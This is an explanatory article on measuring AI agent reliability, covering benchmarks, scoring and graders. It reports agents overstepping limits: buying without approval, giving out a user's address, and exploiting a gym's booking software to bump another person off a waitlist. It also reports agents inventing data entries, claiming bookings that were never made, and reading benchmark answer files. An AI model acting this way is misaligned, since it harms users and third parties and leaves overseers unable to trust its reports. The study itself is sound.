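# How reliable AI systems are at human-like work, and how to measure whether their behaviour stays consistent

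## What reliability means when an AI system does a person's work

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. People now ask how reliable AI agents are. An agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a database. Companies sell agents for errands, office work and programming. Most published tests of agents report a success rate, the share of test tasks that an agent completes. Someone who hands over a job also needs to know whether the agent will do the same thing tomorrow, whether it will still succeed if the request is worded differently, and how bad the damage will be when it fails.

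A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in autumn 2026 describes several such failures. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, had two agents on SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. The one he named "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts but not move money, and "Chief of Staff" had access to his company's Slack, the chat service his staff use. He had used a personal agent since August without trouble when an employee alerted him to a post in the company Slack showing his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring bills. Mac wrote afterwards that the agent had mixed up chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". An Austrian news report, Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, gives a somewhat different account, in which the finance agent had no access to Slack but could exchange messages with the agent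 that did, and the "CFO" title led the second agent to treat the executives' channel as the right place. Other executives could read the figures for about two hours. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different repairs (clearer group names, or a barrier between the agents), and only a record of every step would show which would have helped.

Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, told the same reporter that her agent, from a startup called Instinct, works perfectly 90% of the time. She also said that it sent her a link to approve a bikini, then bought it without her approval. By her account, credit card purchases wait for approval, but this one used store credit and went straight through. Her 90% is an impression, and even a measured 90% would not show whether the other 10% consists of clumsy emails or unwanted purchases, or which errand will go wrong next.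 Newspapers pick up such stories because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, but they are useful for deciding what a test should look for.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. With a chatbot, a person reads the answer and decides what to do. Agents run on the same models in a loop, as the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) explains, so they can act while the user is not looking.

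Software around the model, called the *scaffold*, sends the model an instruction and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that requests an action, such as opening a page or sending a message. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces its next request. This loop continues until the model returns a final message or the scaffold reaches a limit. Consumer products often hide the steps in between.

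A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end result, and its *trajectory* is the sequence of actions within it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same distinctions but calls a run a "trial", a trajectory a "transcript" and the scaffold an "agent harness". A test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together, so a result may not hold for the same model in other software. The guide also separates what an agent reports from what it has done. For example, a run can end with the message that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

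The *grader* is whatever decides whether a run succeeded. It may be a program that checks the database, a person, or another language model with a list of criteria. Programs are fast and repeatable but tend to reject valid results that their programmers did not foresee. Language models handle open-ended work better, but their grades vary and someone has to check them against human judgement.

### Why the same request can end differently

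Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text.

Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, where they always choose the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split between 992 that placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8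 that placed it in "New York City". The answers differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Other people's requests can therefore shift the probabilities slightly, which changes the answer when two tokens are almost tied. After Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload with a smaller model.

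The difference is harmless in a question about Feynman, but in an agent each token becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one, so a small difference can grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced one such case at temperature zero in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Two runs of the same agent, asked to add a feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". This difference in wording led one run to search a single file whose location the model had assumed, and the other to search a whole directory. The run with the narrower search put new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the run with the broader search produced a correct repair. The model was a medium-sized open one, and the example doesn't show how often stronger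 systems split like this, but any agent that builds on its own earlier text can diverge in the same way.

Making a model's arithmetic deterministic would not make an agent behave the same way every time in daily use, because inboxes fill up, websites change, and people seldom phrase a request the same way twice.

### What makes work human-like

Multiple-choice questions have long been a standard way to test language models, but their answers don't depend on one another, so they don't measure how a mistake in one step of a job affects later steps. Mint reported that Shalini Dinesh of Austin let Muse, Meta's agent, organise her son's 13th birthday party. Muse sent the parents the paintball venue's release form, found restaurants that could allow for the guests' allergies and picked out goody bags. But it then merged two invited children with the same first name into one entry on the list of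 replies. If Dinesh hadn't caught the mistake, every later step that relied on the headcount would have used the wrong number.

Exam questions are also meant to include everything needed to answer them, while people who hand over work leave much unsaid. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He assumed that it would check with him before accepting an offer or giving out his address. It did both without asking, and a buyer he did not know turned up at his house late at night. Muse messaged the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb had clicked "always allow" when he connected the agent, evidently without expecting that to cover these actions. The Los Angeles Times also reports a plainer error, in which Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Better instructions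 might have protected his address, but they would not have prevented the price error, since he had already given Muse his minimum.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, rated its test tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a benchmark, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or coordination in real time. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and never more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. On one set of tasks, AI agents did worse on the messier ones than task length alone predicted, though the relationship was loose. Progress over time was similar on messier and tidier tasks. None of the tasks was as messy as writing a research paper, so applying the results to such work takes a good deal of extrapolation.

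Unlike a multiple-choice question, a delegated job may have several acceptable results, including some the test's designer never thought of. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but it failed the test as written. In research work, experts may disagree about whether a report is thorough enough. Differences between runs are therefore not necessarily faults, so a tester has to decide which ones matter.

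When an AI system does a person's work, it may act in systems that belong to other people, where it can harm them in ways that a wrong exam answer cannot. In August 2026 The Indian Express reported on an Australian man who had asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class, without specifying how. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list.

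Some of these actions are also hard to undo. When Benning's agent booked a dinner on an evening when she had other plans, the restaurant agreed to cancel without charging its fee of $50 a head. But after Robb had largely disconnected Muse from his apps, the buyer still knew where he lived, and Mac's colleagues had already seen his balances.

### Four properties that an average hides

The engineering definition of reliability requires a clear idea of failure, a known range of demands on the system and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents currently have none of these. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages it will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. The Princeton group looked instead at industries where failures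 can kill people, and found four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car making, rail signalling and process plants. The everyday examples below come from their paper.

*Consistency* is how similar the results of repeated runs are under the same conditions. An airline's AI agent is inconsistent if the same refund request succeeds on three attempts and fails on two. A success rate doesn't measure consistency, because two agents can each succeed 60% of the time when one always completes the same 60% of tasks and the other has a 60% chance on every task. A manager can assign a person to the tasks that the first agent always fails, but she can't safely leave any task to the second agent. Aviation standards require deterministic behaviour from flight-critical software for a similar reason, and rail standards require predictable signalling so that trains do not receive conflicting routes.

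An agent may give the same result every time it gets the same request and still fail when a detail changes. *Robustness* is how little the results change when the wording, setting or tools change in ways that should not matter. A travel agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" is not robust. Aircraft makers test for robustness by exposing equipment to vibration and extreme temperatures, and chemical engineers study how a small deviation in a process spreads through a plant.

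*Predictability* is whether people can foresee a system's failures. Suppose an agent checks proposed changes to a company's software and reports how confident it is that each one contains a bug. The company blocks every change where that confidence is above 85%. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the company will block many sound changes. Nuclear engineers model the ways a plant can fail and estimate the probability of each, and many safety systems switch to a restricted mode when uncertainty grows too large. Mac had no such warning, and after using his system without trouble since August, he had no reason to expect the post.

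The last property is *bounded harm*, which means that the consequences of failures stay within limits. Two file-management agents may each complete 80% of their tasks, but one sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Aviation sets its strictest targets for the worst outcomes, allowing at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues call this property "safety", in a narrower sense than usual, and exclude it from their overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

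How much of each property an AI system needs depends on the job and on how closely the system is supervised. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little use. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be acceptable when someone checks its work before anything happens, but unacceptable when its output takes effect immediately. Benning's agent went from the first situation to the second when the payment method changed.

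### Consistent and wrong

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) while pursuing goals that its user does not share. An agent can also make more ordinary errors consistently. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared agents with human workers across occupations, found that agents followed much the same procedures whatever the job. But when given images of bills, which people read easily, they struggled to extract the data and made up entries so that they could continue the task. The finding about uniform procedures concerns different tasks, not repeated runs of one task, but an agent that invented the same entries on every run would do very well on a test of consistency alone.

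If Benning is right about the store credit, her agent has a fault of this kind that will recur whenever store credit covers the price. Repeating the errand would confirm that the behaviour is stable, but somebody would still have to judge it unacceptable. The same difficulty is greater with the gym agent, because a grader that checked only whether the user had moved up the list would have counted the run as a success.

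## Whether more capable models have become more reliable

AI agents complete a much larger share of their test tasks than they did two years ago, but that does not mean they have also become more consistent, more robust or easier to predict. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models came out over 24 months, from early-2024 systems such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

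### How the Princeton group compared 15 models

The group used two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, from simple lookups to questions that need several tools, and the agent answers them by browsing the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group kept only the other 26. The errors would have distorted predictability scores as well as success rates, because an agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Almost every agent scored better on predictability after the faulty tasks were removed.

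Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed that setting. Other runs changed the conditions. One set used five rewordings of each instruction, written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In another, tools failed with a probability of 0.2, and in a third the data came back in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or accessing an account without proof of the customer's identity.

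The group used these runs to calculate scores between 0 and 1. Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and safety has its own score. The group designed the scores so that a higher success rate would not automatically raise them. Robustness, for example, is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions. An agent that drops from 30% to 29% when tools fail gets the same robustness score as one that drops from 90% to 87%, although the second completes three times as many tasks.

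### Small and uneven gains

Success rates climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability improved more on τ-bench because its customer service tasks are more structured and so leave fewer ways to go wrong. They don't rule out other causes, such as a difference in difficulty.

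The dashboard gives exact scores for all 15 agents. The table covers five of them, from the most to the least accurate.

| Success rate | Overall reliability | Consistency | Consistency of outcomes only | Predictability | Robustness | Tasks with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 99% |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 98% |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 91% |
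| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 84% |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 67% |

The agent with the best overall score is 0.18 ahead of the least accurate one. About three quarters of that gap comes from predictability, most of the rest from consistency, and almost none from robustness. Predictability has improved largely because recent models' confidence estimates are closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, recent models are not noticeably better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their correct ones, and some of the newest are worse at it than earlier models.

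Consistency hardly follows the success rate. The agent that succeeds on 80.0% of tasks scores 0.77 for consistency, and the one that succeeds on 27.6% scores 0.76. These scores combine whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps, and use similar amounts of time and money. On outcomes alone, the least accurate agent scores 0.80, and only four others score higher. It scores well because it fails so often, and a task it fails in all five runs counts as perfectly consistent. The lowest outcome score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time and so has the most room to vary. A consistency score is therefore of little use to a buyer without the success rate.

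Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers think larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task, but the study did not test this directly. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. On GAIA, the computing resources used for a single task varied widely between runs, which makes costs hard to budget.

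Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Their scores differed more when the instructions were reworded, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard. This is odd because a person would probably find a broken booking system harder to deal with than a reworded request.

The clearest improvement was in rule-breaking. The least accurate agent broke a rule on 33% of tasks, and the most accurate on 1%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach on τ-bench. It is less clear whether the remaining breaches have become milder. In tasks where an agent broke a rule, its worst breach averaged medium severity or higher for ten of the 15 agents, including two that succeed on about 79% of tasks. However, the averages for the best agents are based on few breaches, so they could easily change.

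### How far the Princeton results reach

Some figures from the study are out of date. An earlier version covered 14 models, a number still given in the conference abstract by Rabanser and colleagues, and reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Its formula scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. The final version gives partial credit, so the older figures make agents look less consistent than they were. The group also found that agents could access GAIA's answers during the test. A file in the working folder contained them, and in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted a copy. The group blocked both routes for the final version.

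The two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work people give to agents, and the team ran each one with a single scaffold. The same team runs *HAL*, a Princeton University leaderboard that includes CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on CORE-Bench after the team replaced its own scaffold with one that uses Anthropic's Claude Code, though part of the increase came from correcting grading errors by hand.

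MacAgentBench, a test on Mac computers, shows one way a scaffold can have this effect. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks in a scaffold called OpenClaw and 39.2% with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenClaw comes with ready-made recipes for common chores, and its advantage disappeared on tasks without a recipe. Both comparisons measure success rates, but an agent that follows a fixed recipe would probably also vary less between runs.

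The overall score also involves judgement. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected that equal weights suit few real users, since a financial firm would care far more about a harmful breach than about varying costs. The reviewer also warned that the measures may overlap, so that the average would count the same strength twice, and that the wording of the question can change the confidence a model reports. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which may be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that temperature zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best success rates.

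Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, their own account of the study, that they fixed the list of measures before running the experiments. That removes the worry that they picked measures to make progress look slow after seeing the results, but not the worry about the weights.

### Three identical attempts in November 2026

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tested twelve newer models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks. The tasks were based on more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. Each task gives the agent realistic files, typically nearly 200, some of them outdated or contradictory. Each model attempted every task three times in each scaffold at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One combination of model and scaffold did not work, leaving 53,100 runs. A run succeeds only if it meets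 every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Model | Succeeds on a single attempt | Succeeds on all three | Attempts that fail a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
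| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best model, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. On roughly a quarter of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts but not all. MacAgentBench had found a similar gap in July, when its best combination of model and scaffold solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times.

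Astra's 48.8% is an average over the five scaffolds. Astra succeeded three times on 54.7% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex and on 37.7% in Claude Code, so the choice of scaffold evidently matters to someone who relies on it to repeat a result. Across all the models, that choice explained less than 1% of the variation in success rates.

The grading was strict. One task asked for a restaurant that suited four people and the names of the files the choice was based on. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. The others failed mostly because they did not name the files. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria on naming sources and recognising outdated information, Astra's success rate on a single attempt rose to 74.7%.

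Some of the variation between attempts may also come from the grader. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the twelve models in the test, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. In a separate check, six of 40 unchanged results received both a pass and a fail when automated grading was repeated. An agent that did the same acceptable work three times could therefore be counted as not passing all three.

Across all models, 15.7% of attempts failed a safety criterion. On a task about freight bills, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. But the 15.7% also includes omissions. In the tasks set aside for publication, agents most often failed a safety criterion that requires a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that does not mention the child fails it. Human annotators who checked a sample of the grader's safety decisions agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails,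 so the true failure rate may be lower.

More capable models generally broke fewer rules, but Gemini 4 Carbon was the one clear exception. Its success rate was close to the leaders', yet it failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of attempts, about twice as often as Astra. Part of the difference comes from runs in which it left no files and so failed every criterion. Without those runs, its rate is 15.8%, against 9.1% for Astra.

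### The case that capability is enough

An agent that never fails is consistent by definition, and it can accurately report full confidence every time. On this view, separate work on reliability is a distraction, because reliability will come as success rates approach 100%. Success rates have been rising quickly, and METR's studies of software tasks show rapid gains at any fixed task length.

The Princeton group's scoring method strengthens this argument. Its scores are meant to exclude the effect of the success rate, so a flat reliability score does not mean that agents fail as often as before. If an agent's success rate on the same set of jobs rises from 60% to 90%, it leaves a quarter as many failures to clean up. The person cleaning them up will care more about that drop than about whether the remaining failures are as erratic as before.

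ShellBench also offers some support. When one of Astra's three attempts at a task succeeded, the other two also succeeded 78% of the time. The figure was 75% to 76% for the next three models and only 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent with a higher success rate will repeat its successes more often for that reason alone, but people who expect capability to bring reliability would predict exactly that. The evidence is limited because ShellBench compared models available at one time and did not follow the same developers' models over time.

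Rabanser and colleagues answer that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. Below that level, agents with the same success rate can differ in consistency and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so agents will still be tested on tasks they often fail.

Rabanser and colleagues think the success rate for high-stakes, unsupervised work would have to be between 99.9% and 99.999% before the remaining failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there. They concede that a straight line through their own data would reach full reliability in about three years. But they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so that going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much effort as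 going from 90% to 99%. Neither study can test this forecast, because no agent in either came near 99%. Astra's failure rate on ShellBench was equivalent to 375 tasks in a thousand, compared with one in a thousand for an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

### The same jobs or harder ones

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different jobs in mind. Suppose a firm gives an agent 100 expense claims a month. The agent handles 90 correctly, and a year later a new model handles 99. If the firm still gives it only expense claims, monthly failures fall from ten to one. But the firm may be so pleased that it hands over 100 supplier contracts instead, and the new model may get 90 of those right. The firm then has ten failures a month again, and a mistake in a contract usually costs more than one in an expense claim. Its staff would see no improvement, even though the new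 model is more reliable than the old one at any given job.

The number of users matters in a similar way. Koc and colleagues cite a report from Meta that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up its Muse agent within six weeks of launch. When use grows that quickly, the total number of unwanted purchases and misdirected messages can rise even as agents make fewer of these mistakes per errand.

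However, harder jobs cannot explain the Princeton results, because every model in that study faced the same tasks. The newer models failed fewer of them, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which ones they had failed. A firm that continues to use AI only for expense claims should expect fewer mistakes from a new model, but it may still have to check all 100 claims to find the one that is wrong.

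Neither study measured which jobs people hand over or how those jobs change as models improve, so it remains unknown how often harder work cancels out the gains. A firm can find out for itself by running the old and new models on its existing jobs to measure the improvement, then running the new model on the work it plans to add. The second test is needed because a rise in the success rate from 90% to 99% on expense claims doesn't show how often the model will fail on contracts.

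## Deciding which behaviour must stay the same, and how to score it

Before comparing an old and a new model on its own tasks, a firm has to decide which differences between runs matter. Suppose an airline gives its AI agent the same refund request five times. The agent may pay the same amount each time but open different records, write different messages and take anywhere from one to four minutes. Whether it is consistent depends on which of these the airline needs to stay the same.

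### What has to repeat when an agent handles a refund

Most tests check the end result. τ-bench, for example, compares the database at the end of a run with the one a correct run should leave. Variation in the end result is dangerous for refunds, because an airline that refunds one customer but not another in the same circumstances may damage its reputation and face legal claims, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Variation is harmless where the policy leaves a choice, such as money or a voucher for a customer who would accept either. Someone who asks for holiday ideas may want a different answer each time.

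The sequence of actions an agent takes is harder to score. The Princeton group compares two runs by how often each type of action occurs, and by how many steps must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the agent normally verifies the customer's identity, opens the booking, reads the fare rules and pays the refund. In a second run, it reads the fare rules before it opens the booking. In a third, it pays before it reads the fare rules. Both runs are two edits away from the normal four steps, so both score 0.5 for order and a perfect 1 for the mix of actions. The second run is harmless, but in the third the agent could pay out money that the airline does not owe. An evaluator who cares about order therefore has to state which steps must come before others.

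Auditors need an agent to follow the same steps each time, because they can then check a year of refunds much faster. For creative work, Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the steps out of the score, since an agent that tries several approaches may find a better one. Where the steps do matter, comparing runs by individual software calls may be too detailed. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) defines 24 steps for retail service, such as calculating an amount that no single record contains, so that an evaluator can compare runs by what the agent was doing for the customer.

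Actions that change something, such as issuing a refund, need more attention than those that only look something up. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that actions of the first kind made up 14–18% of steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing look-up. Part of this difference comes from the grading, because an unwanted change alters the database that τ-bench checks and a look-up does not. But a real airline has the same reason to worry more about payments than about searches.

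An agent can also reach the right end result while breaking rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models from 2025 four times on each of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. A model grader checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes failed at least one check. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58% of retail tasks, but on only 24% when a success also had to pass the checks. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on retail end results, but lost by 16% to 27% when the checks were included.

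Cost and time can usually vary within a limit. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on another for the same request. An airline that pays for each call can't budget for that, and a customer waiting in a chat may give up. A difference between 4 calls and 6 would hardly matter.

An agent's tone should often vary, because a message to someone whose flight to a funeral was cancelled should not read like one about a missed weekend trip. The standards behind the message should stay the same. Cao and colleagues warn that an agent may ask some groups of customers for more proof than others. A test of end results would miss this if everyone eventually got the refund. All three of their models scored perfectly for tone, so that check showed no difference between them.

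### Turning a loose job into something a grader can check

"Handle this refund request" leaves too much open to grade. For a cancelled flight, an airline could define the job like this:

At the end of the task, the database must show one refund for the full fare, to the card that paid for the ticket, and the customer must have a message with the correct amount.

The AI system must not make a payment before verifying the customer's identity, open another customer's records, cite a rule that is not in the policy, or report a refund that is not in the database.

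Some differences in the system's behaviour are acceptable. It may use any polite wording, do the look-ups before payment in any order, and give a voucher instead of money if the customer asks for one. It may also make up to 15 tool calls and take up to five minutes.

A forbidden action should fail the run however good the result is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a similar approach for banks. Each bank lists the kinds of action an agent may and may not take, and an agent that fails a safety minimum cannot be approved even if its average performance is high. One drawback of such a strict rule, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their own scoring, is that a misquoted deadline counts as heavily as an unauthorised payment. An airline could fail the run only for serious breaches and count minor ones separately.

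The list of end states also needs testing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a benchmark that counted an agent as successful when it returned nothing, even though such an agent cannot look up information or interpret ticket rules. The same could happen when the airline should refuse a refund, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing would pass every time and look perfectly consistent. Requiring a message that gives the correct reason for the refusal prevents this.

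### Programs, people and models as graders

| Grader | Cost | What it can cover | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Effort to write, then almost nothing per run | Amounts, database entries, order of actions | Rejects valid results that its author did not foresee; misses anything outside its checks |
| Person | High for every run | Everything in the record, including judgement and tone | Disagrees with other people |
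| Model | Usually far below a person's | Explanations, tone and rules written in ordinary language | Too strict or too lenient; different verdicts on the same work |

Programs that score agents make more mistakes than their precision suggests, because precision doesn't count the successful runs they reject. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected expert verdicts on more than 1,300 runs by web agents and found that programs rejected many valid ones. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes that programs gave, but the programs passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. An agent that completes a job in two equally good ways may therefore seem to succeed on one run and fail on the next.

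People are the usual standard for judging other graders, but they disagree too. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest human marks for the same answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average. The model grader's marks almost exactly matched the human average. However, its judgements of whether an answer reached the correct result matched people's less closely for model-written answers (a correlation of 0.62) than for human-written ones (0.76). This is a concern for agent tests, where a model has written everything.

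Model graders can agree closely with people on narrow questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader and people gave the same verdict on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. In nearly all the disagreements, people accepted an answer that the model rejected, often because it was correct but short on detail. In the study by Cao and colleagues, people confirmed 89% of a sample of the faults the model grader reported. That figure does not show how many faults the grader missed. To find out, an evaluator can plant known faults in the records, as *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) did. Its grader found 80% to 89% of them, depending on the type of business.

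A high percentage of matching verdicts can also hide poor agreement. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a model and a program gave the same verdict on 74% of 99 retail conversations. But two graders that each pass most runs will often agree by chance, and here chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because a program that checks the final database and a model that reads the conversation are meant to detect different faults.

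Model graders can also give different verdicts when they grade the same material more than once. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open models grade the same material three times with identical settings. When they judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, their self-agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the most stable model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. These models are older and smaller than the best graders of late 2026, so the figures show that the problem exists but are weak evidence of its present size.

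Newer graders still differ in how strict they are. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), the grader built into a chat-based exam system gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while Claude Fable 5 gave it to 2 under the same rules. The built-in grader worked turn by turn and Claude read the whole conversation at once, which may explain part of the gap. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose essay marks matched human marks equally well could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Moving to a newer version of the same grader shifted marks by as much as 13% of the scale. A firm that changes its grader between two tests could mistake that shift for a change in its agent.

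### How a bad grader makes an agent look unreliable

Suppose an agent handles every refund correctly, but its grader wrongly marks 5% of runs, at random, as failures. The agent then has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of appearing to pass all five runs of a task. Out of 100 tasks, about 23 would show at least one failure, although the agent never made a mistake. With ten runs per task, about 40 tasks would.

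Grading each run three times and taking the majority verdict would cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, and the agent would then appear to pass all five runs on 96% of tasks. But this works only if the errors are independent. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, a majority vote raised the best model's accuracy from 79.4% to just 80.6%. If its errors had been independent and equally common on good and bad summaries, the vote would have raised accuracy to about 89%, so most of the errors evidently recurred. *LLM Judges as Raters* found the same with essays, where averaging repeated marks made them more stable but no more accurate. Comparing the grader's marks with people's marks on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the correctable error.

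Errors that repeat on every run have a different effect. If the answer key is wrong for five tasks out of 100, a perfect agent fails those five on every run, so it looks less capable than it is but still consistent.

τ-bench contained both kinds of error. The 24 faulty airline tasks that the Princeton group left out come from the audit by Cuadron and colleagues. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed every time. Other tasks had the wrong passengers in the key or, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, dates in the past that made the request impossible. Vague instructions can produce random failures instead. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline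 instructions lacked necessary detail. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the key accepted only one. An agent that picked either card would pass on some runs and fail on others.

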